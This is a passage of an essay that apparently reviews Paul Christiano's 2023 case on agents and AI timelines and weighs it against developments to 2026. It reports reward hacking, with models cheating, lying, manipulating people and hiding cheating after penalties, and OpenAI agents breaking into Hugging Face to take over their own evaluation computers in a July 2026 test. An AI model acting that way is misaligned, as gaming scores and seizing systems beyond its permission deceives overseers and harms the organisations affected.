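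If speeding up by one day now gives back *g* days later, and each later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net value is −1 + *g* × *v*. Christiano's central guess was *g* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, which breaks even because −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. He was sympathetic to values of *g* from 0 to 0.9, and noted that *g* could also be negative.

| Days that come back (*g*) | Change in total time | Net value if *v* = 2 | Net value if *v* = 4 |
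|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 days | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 days | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 day | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 days | −2 | −3 |

Dangerous models arrive sooner in every row. Even in the most favourable row, people have slightly less time in total, and they benefit only because more of it comes when they can use it well. When *g* is negative, a high *v* makes the loss worse, because the acceleration takes away the most valuable days.

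The formula is only about timing. Christiano got from break-even to a tentative yes by adding the safety advantages he saw in agents.

### Whether early gains compound

The sign of *g* depends on whether early improvements replace later ones or lead to more of them. If everything in AI, including chips and staff, moved forward by one day, every later model would arrive exactly one day sooner, so *g* would be zero however fast progress was. Christiano points out that *g* must therefore average zero across all kinds of progress. It is positive for an area if somebody would have made most of the same improvements later anyway, and negative if the area's improvements speed up the rest of the field by more than the average.

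He put *g* above zero for software progress and well below zero for progress in chips. In 2023 it was reasonable to count agents as ordinary software because they did hardly any AI research, but an agent that helps build its successor is different. If a better agent brings the next model forward by a day, and researchers who use that model finish the following one a day and a half early, then *g* is −0.5. With Christiano's *v* of 2, the acceleration removes the equivalent of two present days of preparation time. The more agents speed up research, the more likely such a result becomes.

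Money could have a similar effect. Christiano had heard people claim that, because of momentum, acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. He replied that theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggested the opposite, and that he hadn't seen anyone spell out the argument for the momentum claim.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress has two basic causes, steadily improving chips and growing investment. Investment depends on market sentiment, so wolajacy thinks momentum lost in a pause would be hard to regain. wolajacy wants people to build superintelligence and means this as an argument against pausing. But it also counts against the overhang argument, because if investors had ignored agents in 2023, they might not have rushed in later.

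Christiano's example of chips suggests the opposite. If AI companies buy all the chips available today, they can train bigger models next year. But the next boost has to wait until manufacturers make more chips, and the one after that until they build new factories. The high price of short-term compute in 2026 fits his account. But revenue from agents also helped Anthropic sign contracts for chips not yet made, which gives suppliers a reason to expand. So the money that agents attract uses up existing chips and also pays for new ones, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

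### Whether people would use the extra time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that people would do much with a later day. He didn't think there was "any workable plan for reacting to the realization that dangerous capabilities are upon us". His comment came up in the discussion of a survey on the acceleration risks of funding research into language-model capabilities.

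Soares expected that people would either press on regardless, for instance by training models in ways that defeat the tools for inspecting them, or realize they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. In the second case, they would look for another way to build advanced minds, perhaps by emulating human brains. He preferred to start work immediately on hard limits to capabilities and on alternatives to the current kind of AI.

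If people press on regardless, *v* could be 1 or lower. With *v* = 1 and Christiano's *g* of 0.5, a day of acceleration has a net value of −0.5. If people slow down drastically, later time could be very valuable, but most of it would come from the slowdown itself, so the half day gained by improving agents earlier would hardly matter.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was also more confident than Christiano that slowing down is good. He wasn't convinced that present-day humanity is better suited than a later generation to handle the arrival of superintelligence.

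### Building agents, testing them and funding them

People can oppose building better agents and still support publishing tests of them. Christiano wrote his post mainly to defend publication, and he was much more confident about that than about building better agents. The post was about ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, which had just published some results on GPT-4 and Claude but left out transcripts and details of the agents. Christiano wanted the team to eventually share much more.

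He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of publishing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate a model may secure it poorly, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments are also unlikely to act on a danger they haven't seen evidence of. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

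He expected the downside to be smaller because the people pushing hardest for progress already had a good sense of what models could do. They were also short of compute and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. He also doubted that many ideas depended on one publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that models do better when they reason in writing, but the idea didn't spread widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well.

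Christiano helped start the evaluations team, so he wasn't neutral. He acknowledged that his arguments all favored the same side and said this was why he had supported the project to begin with. But Habryka, who disagreed with him about agents, also guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

One commenter worried that AI companies would compete for the best result on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made comparisons harder. METR has since dropped this precaution and now publishes a separate time horizon for each model.

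Another commenter thought test results were good to share but techniques for training the underlying models were not. Anthropic made a roughly similar distinction when it redacted METR's 2026 assessment.

Building better agents is harder to defend than measuring them. Christiano would "strongly discourage" people from doing it to improve safety, because capabilities researchers will look for the same improvements anyway. Another commenter thought it depended on what people would do regardless. If somebody is about to build ChaosGPT, it is clearly useful to test a similar agent in a controlled setting first, but building a better ChaosGPT that nobody else would have tried is probably a bad idea.

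A grant to measure how well agents do real jobs pays for information that may also attract investors. Money for a company that sells agents directly funds better agents and adds to the funding loop. Soares could imagine people using evaluations to set and enforce limits on capabilities, but he didn't expect them to. So for him, the value of funding evaluations depended on whether anyone would act on the results.

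### What happened to the 2023 assumptions

Christiano expected agents to keep working through steps that people could follow. Habryka replied that the fastest way to build agents was probably to train them end to end, which means rewarding a model for completing long tasks and letting it find its own methods. He thought agents trained this way would be hard to inspect and among the hardest kinds of AI to make safe.

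Part of the argument in 2023 was about whether scaffolds worked at all. Habryka knew of no fair example in which splitting a task among several processes did better than a good prompt. A commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had found that it did worse without parts of its scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI would get further by training a model on the task, and that the model would then need much less of a scaffold.

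Habryka seems to have been closer to right about training. Developers now train models in environments that score outcomes. Christiano hadn't opposed training with rewards, but he favoured a version in which an overseer judges each action by the reasoning behind it, regardless of its outcome. Rewarding outcomes encourages shortcuts more than Christiano's version would.

Christiano's prediction about readable steps held up better. Reasoning models still write out their work on hard problems, and agents leave a record of the tools they use. Habryka had predicted that models would increasingly reason internally. A later commenter called this largely falsified, because models struggled to combine even two facts without writing down the intermediate step. Another reply pointed to strange passages that had begun to appear in the written reasoning of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A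 record in plain English is also less useful if nobody can follow the work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that much of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will need AI to review it.

His expectation about reward hacking was less accurate. In 2023 he thought agents could become as useful as people before anyone saw a serious form of it. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures in which he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging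 Face and took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Agents were by then better than people at some tasks but still needed frequent help with longer ones, so serious reward hacking appeared before they were as useful as people.

That removes much of the safety advantage that had led Christiano to lean towards yes. But a chatbot trained for high scores can also learn to cheat, so this doesn't show that agents are more dangerous than other equally capable AI systems.

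Agents are also no longer neglected, since large developers now treat them as a main product. By Christiano's reasoning, *g* falls as investment in an area rises, because fewer easy improvements are left for later investors to rush to fund. His guess of 0.5 may have been reasonable for 2023 but is probably too high for agents now.

It may have been too high even then. Herd later reviewed his own predictions and attributed the slow start of agents mainly to weaknesses in the models. Christiano had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that technical factors would largely determine when agents succeeded. If Herd was right, more money for scaffolds in 2023 wouldn't have made agents much more capable, and early work on scaffolds neither took away much of the time people had to prepare nor restored much of it.

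Policy responded as capabilities grew, but more slowly than the models improved. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter *AI #196* listed a new national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences and reported that senators were calling for action on AI. A few days later, his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* discussed five elements that Amodei wants any effective AI law to contain. So a day in late 2026 was probably worth more for policy than a day in 2023, as Christiano had predicted. But the senators' call and Amodei's list don't restrain anyone until lawmakers act on them, and a high *v* depends on people finishing such work in time.

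### Christiano in November 2026

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without taking precautions that would slow them down.

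Christiano said the most obvious way his predictions had been wrong was that AI had moved "way faster" than he expected. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the interview, quotes him on two recent developments that had changed his mind: how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and reports from METR and Anthropic that the company's pace had doubled.

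The doubled pace shows that the work of 2023 to 2025 hadn't used up so many of the easy improvements that progress slowed. If agents caused most of the doubling, as METR believes, then better agents were speeding up later progress, which is what we would expect if *g* were negative. The overhang argument could still be right, because progress in late 2026 might have been even more sudden without the earlier work on agents.

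A short timeline also weakens the case for giving up a day now. If superintelligence is a year away, any time regained has to come within that year, and a day next summer may not be worth twice as much as a day this winter. If *v* falls to 1.2 and *g* stays at 0.5, the net value is −0.4. The doublings Christiano expects in the value of time could still happen within a year if governments suddenly took the danger seriously, but that is a lot to assume.

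In 2023 Christiano was ambivalent about many forms of pause. Now, Patel reports, he wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He worries that a company might build a dangerous system, try to delay using it, and then have it stolen. If China stole it, the American developers might feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Later time is worth more than time now only if people can still choose to stop, so he wants to use time now to make sure they can. Christiano and Wiblin also list governance and risk management among the things to prepare before slowing down matters most.

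Lifland (2026) wants a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, half a day saved by earlier work on agents would make very little difference.
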